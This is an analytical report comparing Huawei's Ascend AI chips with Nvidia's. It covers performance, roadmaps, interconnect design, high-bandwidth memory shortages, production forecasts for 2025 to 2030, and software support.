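The 950DT has about half the H100's FP8 speed and slightly more memory bandwidth. Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind because Nvidia first shipped the H100 in 2022. Given the 950DT's lower speed, that estimate is slightly generous to Huawei. The lag in bandwidth is shorter, since the H200, Nvidia's first chip with more than 4 terabytes per second, came out in 2024.

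The B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's FP4 speed and 4.5 times its FP8 speed. The B300's logic dies have about twice the total area, which accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI attributes the rest to denser transistors, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic circuits.

The gap is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips tie on bandwidth. But the 950DT has no authoritative price. If it cost $30,000, the B300 would offer 5 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.5 times as much bandwidth. The purchase price also leaves out electricity and networking, and a buyer needs more of both to get the same arithmetic from weaker chips.

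When Huawei launched the Atlas 350, a card that carries the 950PR, it compared the card with the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. The head of Huawei's Ascend business put the card's FP4 speed at 1.56 PFLOPS, about 2.8 times the H20's, according to TrendForce (2026). But the H20 has no FP4 hardware, so the comparison isn't like-for-like. The H20 also has more than twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 a closer match because its FP4 speed and bandwidth are similar to the 950PR's.

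### Why the 950 is slower than the 910C in FP16

The 950DT reaches about 550 TFLOPS in FP16, roughly 30% less than the 910C. By Epoch AI's conversion, the 910C, which lacks FP8, counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents and the 950DT as about 0.5.

Huawei used less silicon in the 950 than in the 910C, with two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of about 665. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

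By the yield formula, the smaller dies would give Huawei more computing power per wafer. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 35% of the smaller dies would be free of defects, compared with 18% of the larger ones. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many good dies. Each smaller die has about a third less FP16 speed, but the good dies from one wafer would still provide more than twice as much FP16 computing power in total.

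Huawei also gave some of the 950's area to circuits that let programmers write code in a style closer to CUDA.

Huawei's own projections imply that each 950DT will do less training work than a 910C. Xu said that a system of 8,192 950DT chips would train models 17 times as fast as Huawei's existing system of 384 910C chips. The new system would have 21 times as many chips, so each would do about 80% as much training work. Some of that loss may come from coordinating a larger system. In inference, where the 950DT can use FP4, Xu projected a 26.5-fold gain, or about 24% more per chip.

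The 950PR also has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used a slower type of memory, similar to that in phones, because it had too little HBM in early 2026. The lower bandwidth matters less in prefill, the job Huawei sells the 950PR for.

### How the roadmap changed in a year

In September 2025 Xu promised a new generation every year, each with twice the arithmetic speed of the last. In September 2026 another Huawei chairman, David Wang, moved the 960's dates forward and added the 980, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026).

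| | September 2025 roadmap | September 2026 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960 | One chip, Q4 2027, 4 PFLOPS in FP4 | 960DT, Q1 2027, 4 PFLOPS; 960PR, Q3 2027, 8 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028, 8 PFLOPS in FP4 | 2028, perhaps 14 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029, reportedly 28 PFLOPS in FP4 |

The 960DT is essentially the original 960 with an earlier date. Wang said it would be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter of 2027, only one quarter after the 950DT is due. "Ready" could mean anything from finished samples to volume sales. The 960PR is a bigger change, because its FP4 speed is twice the original target, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie 2026) cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still need a datasheet to confirm them.

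The new roadmap explains why Epoch AI has published two different figures for Huawei's expected progress. Epoch's full report has performance rising fourfold from the 950 to the 970, which matches the 2025 plan to go from 2 to 8 PFLOPS in FP4. A week after Wang's speech, a summary of that report, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), gave a sevenfold gain over two generations. The summary doesn't show the calculation, but a 970 with 14 PFLOPS would produce that gain. That is half the speed reported for the 980, which is consistent with Wang's statement that Huawei's chips would keep doubling.

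Somala and Bye attribute part of the planned improvement to a design that favours low-precision formats. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so circuits for very short numbers can be tiny. A designer can therefore increase FP4 speed without denser transistors, provided the chip can supply the extra circuits with data. Nvidia did something similar with the B300, which is 50% faster than the B200 in FP4 but no faster in FP8, so a model that needs FP8 wouldn't benefit from the added speed.

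The accelerated dates also affect the size of the gap. Epoch AI's full report expected it to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, which is the ratio of Rubin's FP4 speed to the 950's. If Huawei delivers on time, the gap will be smaller for most of that year:

| Chips compared | Huawei chip due | Nvidia's lead in FP4 | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and 950DT | Q4 2026 | 6.75× | 2× |
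| Rubin and 950DT | Q4 2026 | 17.5× | 5.5× |
| Rubin and 960DT | Q1 2027 | 8.75× | 2.3× |
| Rubin and 960PR | Q3 2027 | 4.4× | 9× |

The 960PR would bring Huawei closer to Nvidia in FP4 than it is today, but it would have only about a ninth of Rubin's bandwidth. Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in inference, and by that figure its lead over the 960PR would rise to about 6 times. In FP8, Rubin would have almost 9 times the performance of the 960DT, about double the current ratio between the B300 and the 950DT.

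The lag in years also depends on the number format. Under the old roadmap, Huawei would have come close to the B200's FP4 speed in late 2028, four years after Nvidia. The 960PR would do so less than three years after Nvidia. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030. That forecast is easier to defend for overall performance than for FP4 alone. Nvidia's Feynman could widen the gap again in 2028.

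### What Huawei has delivered so far

Huawei launched the 950PR on 20 March 2026, within the quarter it had promised. It had advertised 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 950 series, but the Atlas 350 card reaches only 1.56, and the fastest 950PR in Huawei's technical documents reaches 1.78.

The 950DT is due by the end of December 2026, so it isn't late yet. Huawei Cloud was already promoting services based on it in June, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei Cloud targets Agentic AI race with Ascend 950DT* (2026), but that doesn't show any chips had shipped. In September Wang said Ascend 950 "SuperPoDs", Huawei's name for its large linked systems, were in commercial use at scale. He didn't say whether they contained the DT or the PR, and Huawei had planned systems with each.

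The largest of these systems, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is also due by the end of the year. Huawei designed it for up to 8,192 chips. The machine Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026).

Huawei has a longer record with its 384-chip system. Xu reported more than 300 installations in September 2025, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported more than 1,000 a year later. 华尔街见闻 attributes the 1,000 installations to the newer 950 systems, but the text of Wang's speech refers to the 910C.

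### How the two companies link their chips

Nvidia and Huawei both connect a limited group of chips, called a scale-up domain, with their fastest network, and use a slower network to connect several groups. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper cables and switches. In the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, each chip can send and receive at the same time, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. All 72 can do this at once, which makes the network "non-blocking". Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second per chip.

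Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a cloud version of the 384-chip system, connects 910C chips across 16 racks. It uses copper inside each rack and optical fibre between racks, because copper can't carry fast signals that far. Its non-blocking network gives each chip about 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

The Atlas 950 is too large for a non-blocking network, so Huawei builds it in layers:

1. A cabinet holds 64 chips with short, fast connections.
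2. Sixteen cabinets form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips.

The machine shown in July was the size of one pod, so it could not demonstrate the third layer.

| System | Chips | Each chip can send | Non-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
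| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |

Both companies usually advertise twice these speeds for their newer chips, because they add sending and receiving together.

Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack. It would also have 114 times as many chips. Seven Rubin racks would match its FP8 computing power, while Huawei's system would fill 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres. The Atlas would still have an advantage for work that needs a very large number of chips on one fast interconnect, because data moving between the seven Nvidia racks would have to use a slower network.

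### Why the advertised bandwidth can mislead

Huawei gives the Atlas 950's total interconnect bandwidth as 16 petabytes per second, which is 8,192 chips multiplied by 2 terabytes per second each. This figure measures how much data the chips can send into and receive from the network. It would be the same even if the links in the middle of the network could carry much less.

Suppose that 64 chips in a cabinet can each send 1 terabyte per second, but the links leaving the cabinet can carry only 16 terabytes per second in total. A chip sending data to another cabinet gets its full terabyte per second if no other chip is using those links. If all 64 send data out at once, each gets a quarter of a terabyte per second. A job that keeps three quarters of its traffic inside the cabinet would still run at full speed, while one that sends all its traffic outside would take four times as long to move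 its data.

A more useful measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross between two halves of the system at once. Buyers would also want to know how fast distant pairs of chips can exchange data under load. Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither figure, so outsiders can't tell how severe the bottlenecks are.

### The cost in power and failures

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72. Huawei's system can do about 1.7 times as much FP16 arithmetic per second, so it uses roughly 2.3 times as much power for the same computing speed. SemiAnalysis did not consider this decisive, because China has plenty of electricity.

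Optical links use some of the power. For the 960, Huawei has developed a component, Hi-ONE, that puts the optics close to the chips. Wang said that 5,500 of these would replace 48,000 conventional optical modules in a 4,096-chip system and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei plans an air-cooled version for the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one for the fourth. The 2025 roadmap had scheduled a 15,488-chip system for that quarter. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still reports clusters of that size, with up to 120,000 PFLOPS.

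More chips and cables also mean more frequent failures. If each chip and its links failed once every five years on average, an 8,192-chip system would have a failure about every five hours. Seven Rubin racks, which have similar FP8 performance but only 504 chips, would have one every three and a half days. A single failure can interrupt an entire training run because the chips have to wait for one another.

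Xu said Huawei's network detects a faulty optical path and switches to another within about 100 nanoseconds, and that its optical links are 100 times more reliable than before. Wang claimed Hi-ONE would double the time between failures and keep the 960 system available 99.8% of the time, which still allows about 18 hours of downtime a year.

### Huawei's case for large systems

Xu accepts the manufacturing limits that Huawei's critics point to. He expects mainland China to lag in process technology for a relatively long time, so Huawei has to get its computing power from the processes it can use. He argues that Huawei can use its three decades of experience in telecoms networks to make thousands of weaker chips work like one computer.

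This approach particularly suits models that use a mixture of experts, as many recent ones do, including DeepSeek's. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts across hundreds of chips. Each chip then holds fewer parameters and can process tokens from many users each time it reads those parameters from memory, which makes better use of its bandwidth. The chips exchange many small messages, so the delay on each message can matter more than the capacity of each link.

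A model that runs comfortably on a few chips gains little from a huge domain. The Atlas 950 is also a poor fit for jobs that constantly move large amounts of data between distant chips, because they would run into its bottlenecks.

Wang argued that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters built from ordinary servers. In Huawei's simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips achieved 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from eight-chip servers. According to 李, another Huawei executive at the same event gave a smaller improvement, from 20% to 35% (a factor of 1.75).

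The smaller gain is more plausible. If communication takes 40% of training time, eliminating it entirely would make training 1.67 times as fast. Communication would have to take at least 43% of the time for a factor of 1.75, and at least 64% for a factor of 2.75, unless the larger domains also reduced other delays. The comparison is also with eight-chip servers, which are easier to beat than Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

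Huawei has better evidence for inference, where it has measured results. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo et al., 2025) describes running DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies. In decode, the system produced 1,943 tokens per second per chip while keeping the wait for each token below 50 milliseconds. Lowering that limit to 15 milliseconds reduced output to 538 tokens per second per chip. In prefill, the system processed 6,688 tokens per second per chip.

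These results were better than published ones for Nvidia's H100 and H800, relative to each chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. That is an achievement for Huawei's engineers, although the comparison favours the 910C in decode because it has nearly a fifth more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the H100. The test also used a non-blocking network of 384 chips, so it provides little evidence about how well the Atlas 950's layered network will work.

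## Memory supply and the number of chips produced

Huawei's plan to link thousands of weaker chips only works if the company can make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on that number. Forecasts of Huawei's output for a single year have differed by a factor of four, partly because forecasters counted different things.

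### Why HBM is scarcer than logic dies

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire gave two sets of assumptions about Chinese yields. The generous set assumes that 30% of dies and 75% of packages work, and the low set assumes 10% and 50%. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, and each 910C needs two dies. With 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, Huawei could therefore make about 2.2 million 910Cs a year on the generous assumptions and 480,000 on the low ones.

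SMIC probably has that capacity to spare. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will support only 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, half as many as SMIC's wafers would allow even on the low assumptions.

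HBM is difficult to make because manufacturers have to stack memory dies and connect them through thousands of vertical holes filled with metal. Taller stacks are more likely to contain a fault. If each layer had a 95% chance of being added without a fault, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work, and 54% of twelve-layer stacks.

China's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that its government also saw memory as the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services. Since then, the shortage has pushed up prices. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels.

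Logic and packaging could still limit Huawei's production. McGuire suspects that SMIC is struggling, based on the Ascend 950 having less computing power than the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from September 2025, attributed that year's shortage partly to the difficulty of packaging two dies together. If wafers or packaging ran out before memory did, Huawei would make fewer chips than Epoch AI's memory-based estimates suggest.

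### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT has begun to make HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory used in Nvidia's B300. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it was producing small quantities. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial stage, and reported that mass production was possible in 2027.

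The most detailed account was Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published in late October. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same number of good parts. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents, and one said that it performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

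Huawei's 950DT would fall short of its promised memory bandwidth if its memory ran only at HBM3 speed. Huawei has promised 4 terabytes per second from four HBM stacks, or 1 terabyte per second from each. The HBM3E standard allows up to 1.23 terabytes per second per stack, but HBM3 allows only about 0.82, which would give the chip about 3.3 in total. Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes the memory, which it calls HiZQ 2.0.

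Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026. They were right that CXMT could make it, but yields are still poor. Meanwhile, Samsung is selling the next generation, HBM4, and has shipped samples of the one after that.

### A chip designed around ordinary memory

Huawei got around the HBM shortage with the 950PR, which left the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses phone-type memory close to LPDDR, which CXMT was already making in large volumes at the start of 2026. In a purported photograph of the chip, what look like memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT may also have designed a custom memory for Huawei. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a type of HBM, so a count of chips with Chinese HBM could be several times higher if it relied on Huawei's labels.

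The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, so their prices suggest how much the 950DT's better memory is worth. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the 950PR sold for more than 80,000 yuan, while Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT. Packaging and strong demand may explain part of the difference. The 950DT's price had risen by 20 to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, a little over half the new one, when it found Huawei level with Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, Nvidia's B300 offers almost twice as much bandwidth and more than six times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT.

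### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column converts the results to H100-equivalents, at about 0.5 for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Older foreign stock and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 344,000 |
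| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **about 880,000** |

The 750,000 figure comes from a press report on Huawei's shipping plans, so half of the total is a company target. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips may be based on the same plans.

The 910C figure depends on memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues put the stockpile at 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI calculates what was left for 2026 as follows:

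1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, or about 166 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. If 80% of packages worked, those chips used up about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same packaging yield.

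Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. The 280,000 figure depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. It would fall to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% instead of 80%, and rise to 410,000 if Huawei got 90%.

To estimate Chinese HBM production, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's wafer use for HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so most of this growth comes too late to add to 2026 production. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the output of XMC, a smaller producer.

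The estimate of 240,000 chips now looks too high. If CXMT began limited HBM3E production in November or December, that memory would reach finished chips in the spring of 2027. Huawei could reach 240,000 in 2026 only if CXMT's trial output was already large or if the 950DT can use slower memory. Epoch AI also assumes that each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory. With the 144 gigabytes in Huawei's roadmap, the same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips.

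The 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM are the least certain part. Epoch AI inferred the quantity indirectly and calls it "highly speculative".

Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the chips Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026 but 44% of their computing power in H100-equivalents, because the 910C is faster than the 950 by that measure. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. To produce as much computing power in 2027, Huawei would have to replace the 910C's 344,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times what it gets from chips with Chinese HBM in 2026.

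### The gap in total output

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would have between six and seven times as much computing power. Huawei's total output would therefore have 3.8% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

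Huawei does slightly better on memory bandwidth, which is the more relevant measure for generating text. Its 1.5 million chips would have the combined bandwidth of about 1.1 million H100s, or roughly 5% of the Nvidia total that Epoch AI's figures imply.

China can also import computing power. In one of McGuire's scenarios, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, so they would provide more than three times the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes that year. By May, Washington had approved 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. If all of them reached China and were as fast as an H200, they would roughly match Huawei's output.

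### Forecasts of 2025 production

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Bloomberg's sources put production of the 910C alone at about 300,000. In December, McGuire used 400,000 as his main case and 800,000 as an extreme one.

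McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher forecast three months earlier. He credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But the closest figure in the September report is 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, which assumes that Huawei would have only Chinese HBM. McGuire may have confused the two years.

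| Date | Forecaster | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 910Cs | 700,000 |
| December 2025 | McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| December 2025 | McGuire, extreme case | 800,000 | 2 million |
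| **2026** | **Epoch AI, later estimate** | **800,000** | **1.5 million** |

If Epoch AI's later estimate is right, the Commerce Department's figure was too low by a factor of four and McGuire's main case by a factor of two, while Patel and colleagues were almost exactly right. But Epoch AI takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis, so the match between the two estimates isn't independent confirmation.

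Huawei's count of its 384-chip systems is weak evidence of how many 910Cs it made in 2025. The 1,000 installations would need at least 384,000 of the chips, but the count includes systems from 2026 and leaves out chips in ordinary servers.

### Were the forecasters counting the same thing?

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up chips and dies. A 910C contains two logic dies, and the older 910B contains one. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would produce up to 1 million dies in 2025. About 600,000 of them would go into 910Cs, enough for 300,000 chips. If Huawei put the other 400,000 into 910Bs, the total would be 700,000 chips, not far from SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

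Bloomberg's figures for 2026 support this reading. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C, which has two dies, and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which matches the article's total of 1.6 million dies. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said Bloomberg's figures validated the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, because they implied production of 300,000 in 2025. But he was comparing production of the 910C alone with a figure for all AI chips.

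The country of manufacture could explain more of the gap. If the Commerce Department meant only chips with dies made in China, its figure of 200,000 might be compatible with a total of 800,000, because Huawei also had its stock of TSMC dies. The department could then have been right about China's manufacturing, but its figure would have been a poor guide to how many AI chips Chinese companies could buy. McGuire notes that no outsider knows how many of Huawei's 2025 chips used dies from SMIC.

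The errors matter less for the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in his main case and about 5% in his extreme one, so even doubling Huawei's output would leave a very large gap. But for China's AI companies, the difference between 400,000 and 800,000 chips is a large part of their supply.

### Forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues predicted that without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. They estimated that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although the two estimates assume different chips. They expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it lasted into 2026. Patel and colleagues also considered phone-type memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei chose it for the 950PR, which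 accounts for half of Epoch AI's 2026 total.

If Huawei reaches 1.5 million, McGuire's main case will again have been too low, this time by a third, and Bloomberg's forecast of 700,000 will have been less than half the actual number, partly because its sources didn't mention a chip with ordinary memory. The year isn't over, so it is too early to judge these forecasts.

McGuire's main case for 2027 was 2 million chips, and his extreme case was 4 million. He expected Huawei's computing power to fall to 1–2% of Nvidia's because Nvidia's chips would improve faster.

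### Could supply exceed Chinese demand?

Bernstein forecast that China's supply of AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, Zuhair reports in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. The headline is stronger than the article's text, which describes a surplus as a possibility. Bernstein expected Huawei to solve its HBM problem and build more factories of its own. McGuire instead predicted a worsening shortage, because demand for computing power was growing faster than Chinese production.

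So far, events have been consistent with McGuire's view. According to Peddie, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand. It has put off selling its AI chips abroad for the same reason, and prices are rising even for the older 910C. A surplus in 2028 is still possible if memory production grows quickly. But a surplus wouldn't necessarily mean Huawei had caught up, because it could also arise if buyers could get enough Nvidia chips and demand for Chinese ones fell.

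### Projections for 2028

Epoch AI's projection for 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM, not those with smuggled HBM or ordinary memory. It assumes that CXMT will use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that XMC will add a tenth as much. In the projection, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 65% as other Chinese chip companies compete for it.

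On these assumptions, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about eight times as many as Chinese HBM supports in 2026. Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. The table shows how Nvidia's lead would change.

| Nvidia's lead, counting only Chinese HBM for Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
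| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The third row is the product of the first two. By 2028 memory would be much less of a constraint, but Huawei would get far less computing power than Nvidia from each gigabyte.

The recovery in memory supply depends heavily on yield. If CXMT adds HBM wafers at a steady rate between those year-end figures, chips finished in 2028 will use about seven times as many wafers as those finished in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's supply of usable HBM grows roughly tenfold, even though its share of CXMT's output falls, so better yields and denser memory have to make up the difference. If CXMT's yield stayed at 20 to 30%, Huawei would probably miss the projection even with all the planned wafers.

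CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly. It is earning record revenue from ordinary memory, and every wafer it moves to HBM at a 25% yield means giving up some of those sales. To meet the projection, it would have to raise HBM's share of its wafers from about 9% in 2026 to 20% in 2028.

Competition for CXMT's memory could be stronger than Epoch AI assumes. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are already testing CXMT's HBM3E. If Huawei got 50% of the supply instead of 65%, its 2028 output would be nearly a quarter lower.

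Epoch AI based its 2028 projection on Huawei's original Ascend 960, but Huawei has since announced the 960PR, which can do three times as much FP4 arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. That would cut the lead of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra on this measure from almost 11 times to less than 4 times.

The 960PR may not need HBM. Its planned bandwidth is a quarter of the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei could be using ordinary memory again. If so, Huawei could make many more chips in 2028 than the supply of Chinese HBM would allow, and Epoch AI's 1% would be a poor forecast of its total output. Production would then depend more on SMIC, because the chips would need more logic per gigabyte of memory.

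### Projections for 2030

In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of the year and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. It would be a smaller share of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia keeps growing.

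Two million wafers is a generous assumption, since Epoch AI also cites an estimate of 1.4 million for China's capacity. But forecasts of CXMT's growth have risen. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the company to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, while the newer SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses imply about 500,000 in 2028.

Epoch AI also assumed that the Ascend 980 would have 16 PFLOPS in FP4, but Huawei reportedly promised 28 in its September roadmap, with the same 384 gigabytes of memory. If the chip's FP8 speed rose in proportion and SMIC could supply enough logic, Huawei's output in this scenario would be 21 to 32 million H100-equivalents. That would still be well short of Nvidia's 2028 output, and the estimate depends heavily on the specifications of a chip that Huawei doesn't plan to release until 2029.

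More foreign memory would help Huawei sooner than any of this. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output, instead of less than 4%. In another Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and reaches 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. If Washington relaxed its controls on HBM, the effect could be similar without any smuggling.

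## Training and running large models on Chinese chips

On paper, the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s. How much useful work they do depends on software and how long a large cluster can run without a failure. Chinese companies now serve popular models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese hardware.

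The public evidence is stronger for inference than for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training, which follows, includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on chosen examples, and usually needs less computing power.

### What software does between a model and a chip

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations on large tables of numbers. A chip can't run that description directly. The software underneath has to do four things:

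1. It picks a kernel for each operation. A kernel is a small program written for a particular type of chip.
2. It cuts the tables into tiles that fit into the fast memory on the die, so that the arithmetic circuits don't run out of data.
3. It divides the model among many chips and moves partial results between them.
4. For inference, it groups requests from many users and keeps track of each one's KV cache.

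New model designs often include operations that run poorly on existing kernels. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked performance after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. On AMD's MI355X chip, V4 at first produced one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers raised throughput more than 100-fold on the same chip, mostly by replacing general-purpose code with specialised kernels.

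### CANN and CUDA

Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN both cover these steps, but far more people have used and improved CUDA. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in software or in its next chip. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to try.

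Nvidia and Ascend chips also need different kinds of code. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the hardware runs thousands of threads at once. The Ascend 910C applies each instruction to a whole block of numbers, and the programmer has to plan how data moves through small buffers on the die. Ascend chips have separate cores for matrix multiplication and for simpler arithmetic, and each can run its own code. Moving a fast CUDA kernel to Ascend can therefore mean redesigning it.

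Huawei has tried to make this easier. It began releasing CANN's source code in August 2025, and the Ascend 950 supports Nvidia's style of programming. Buyers were happier with the 950PR partly because it was more compatible with CUDA, according to a Reuters report quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR Just Won Over Chinese Customers by Mimicking CUDA*.

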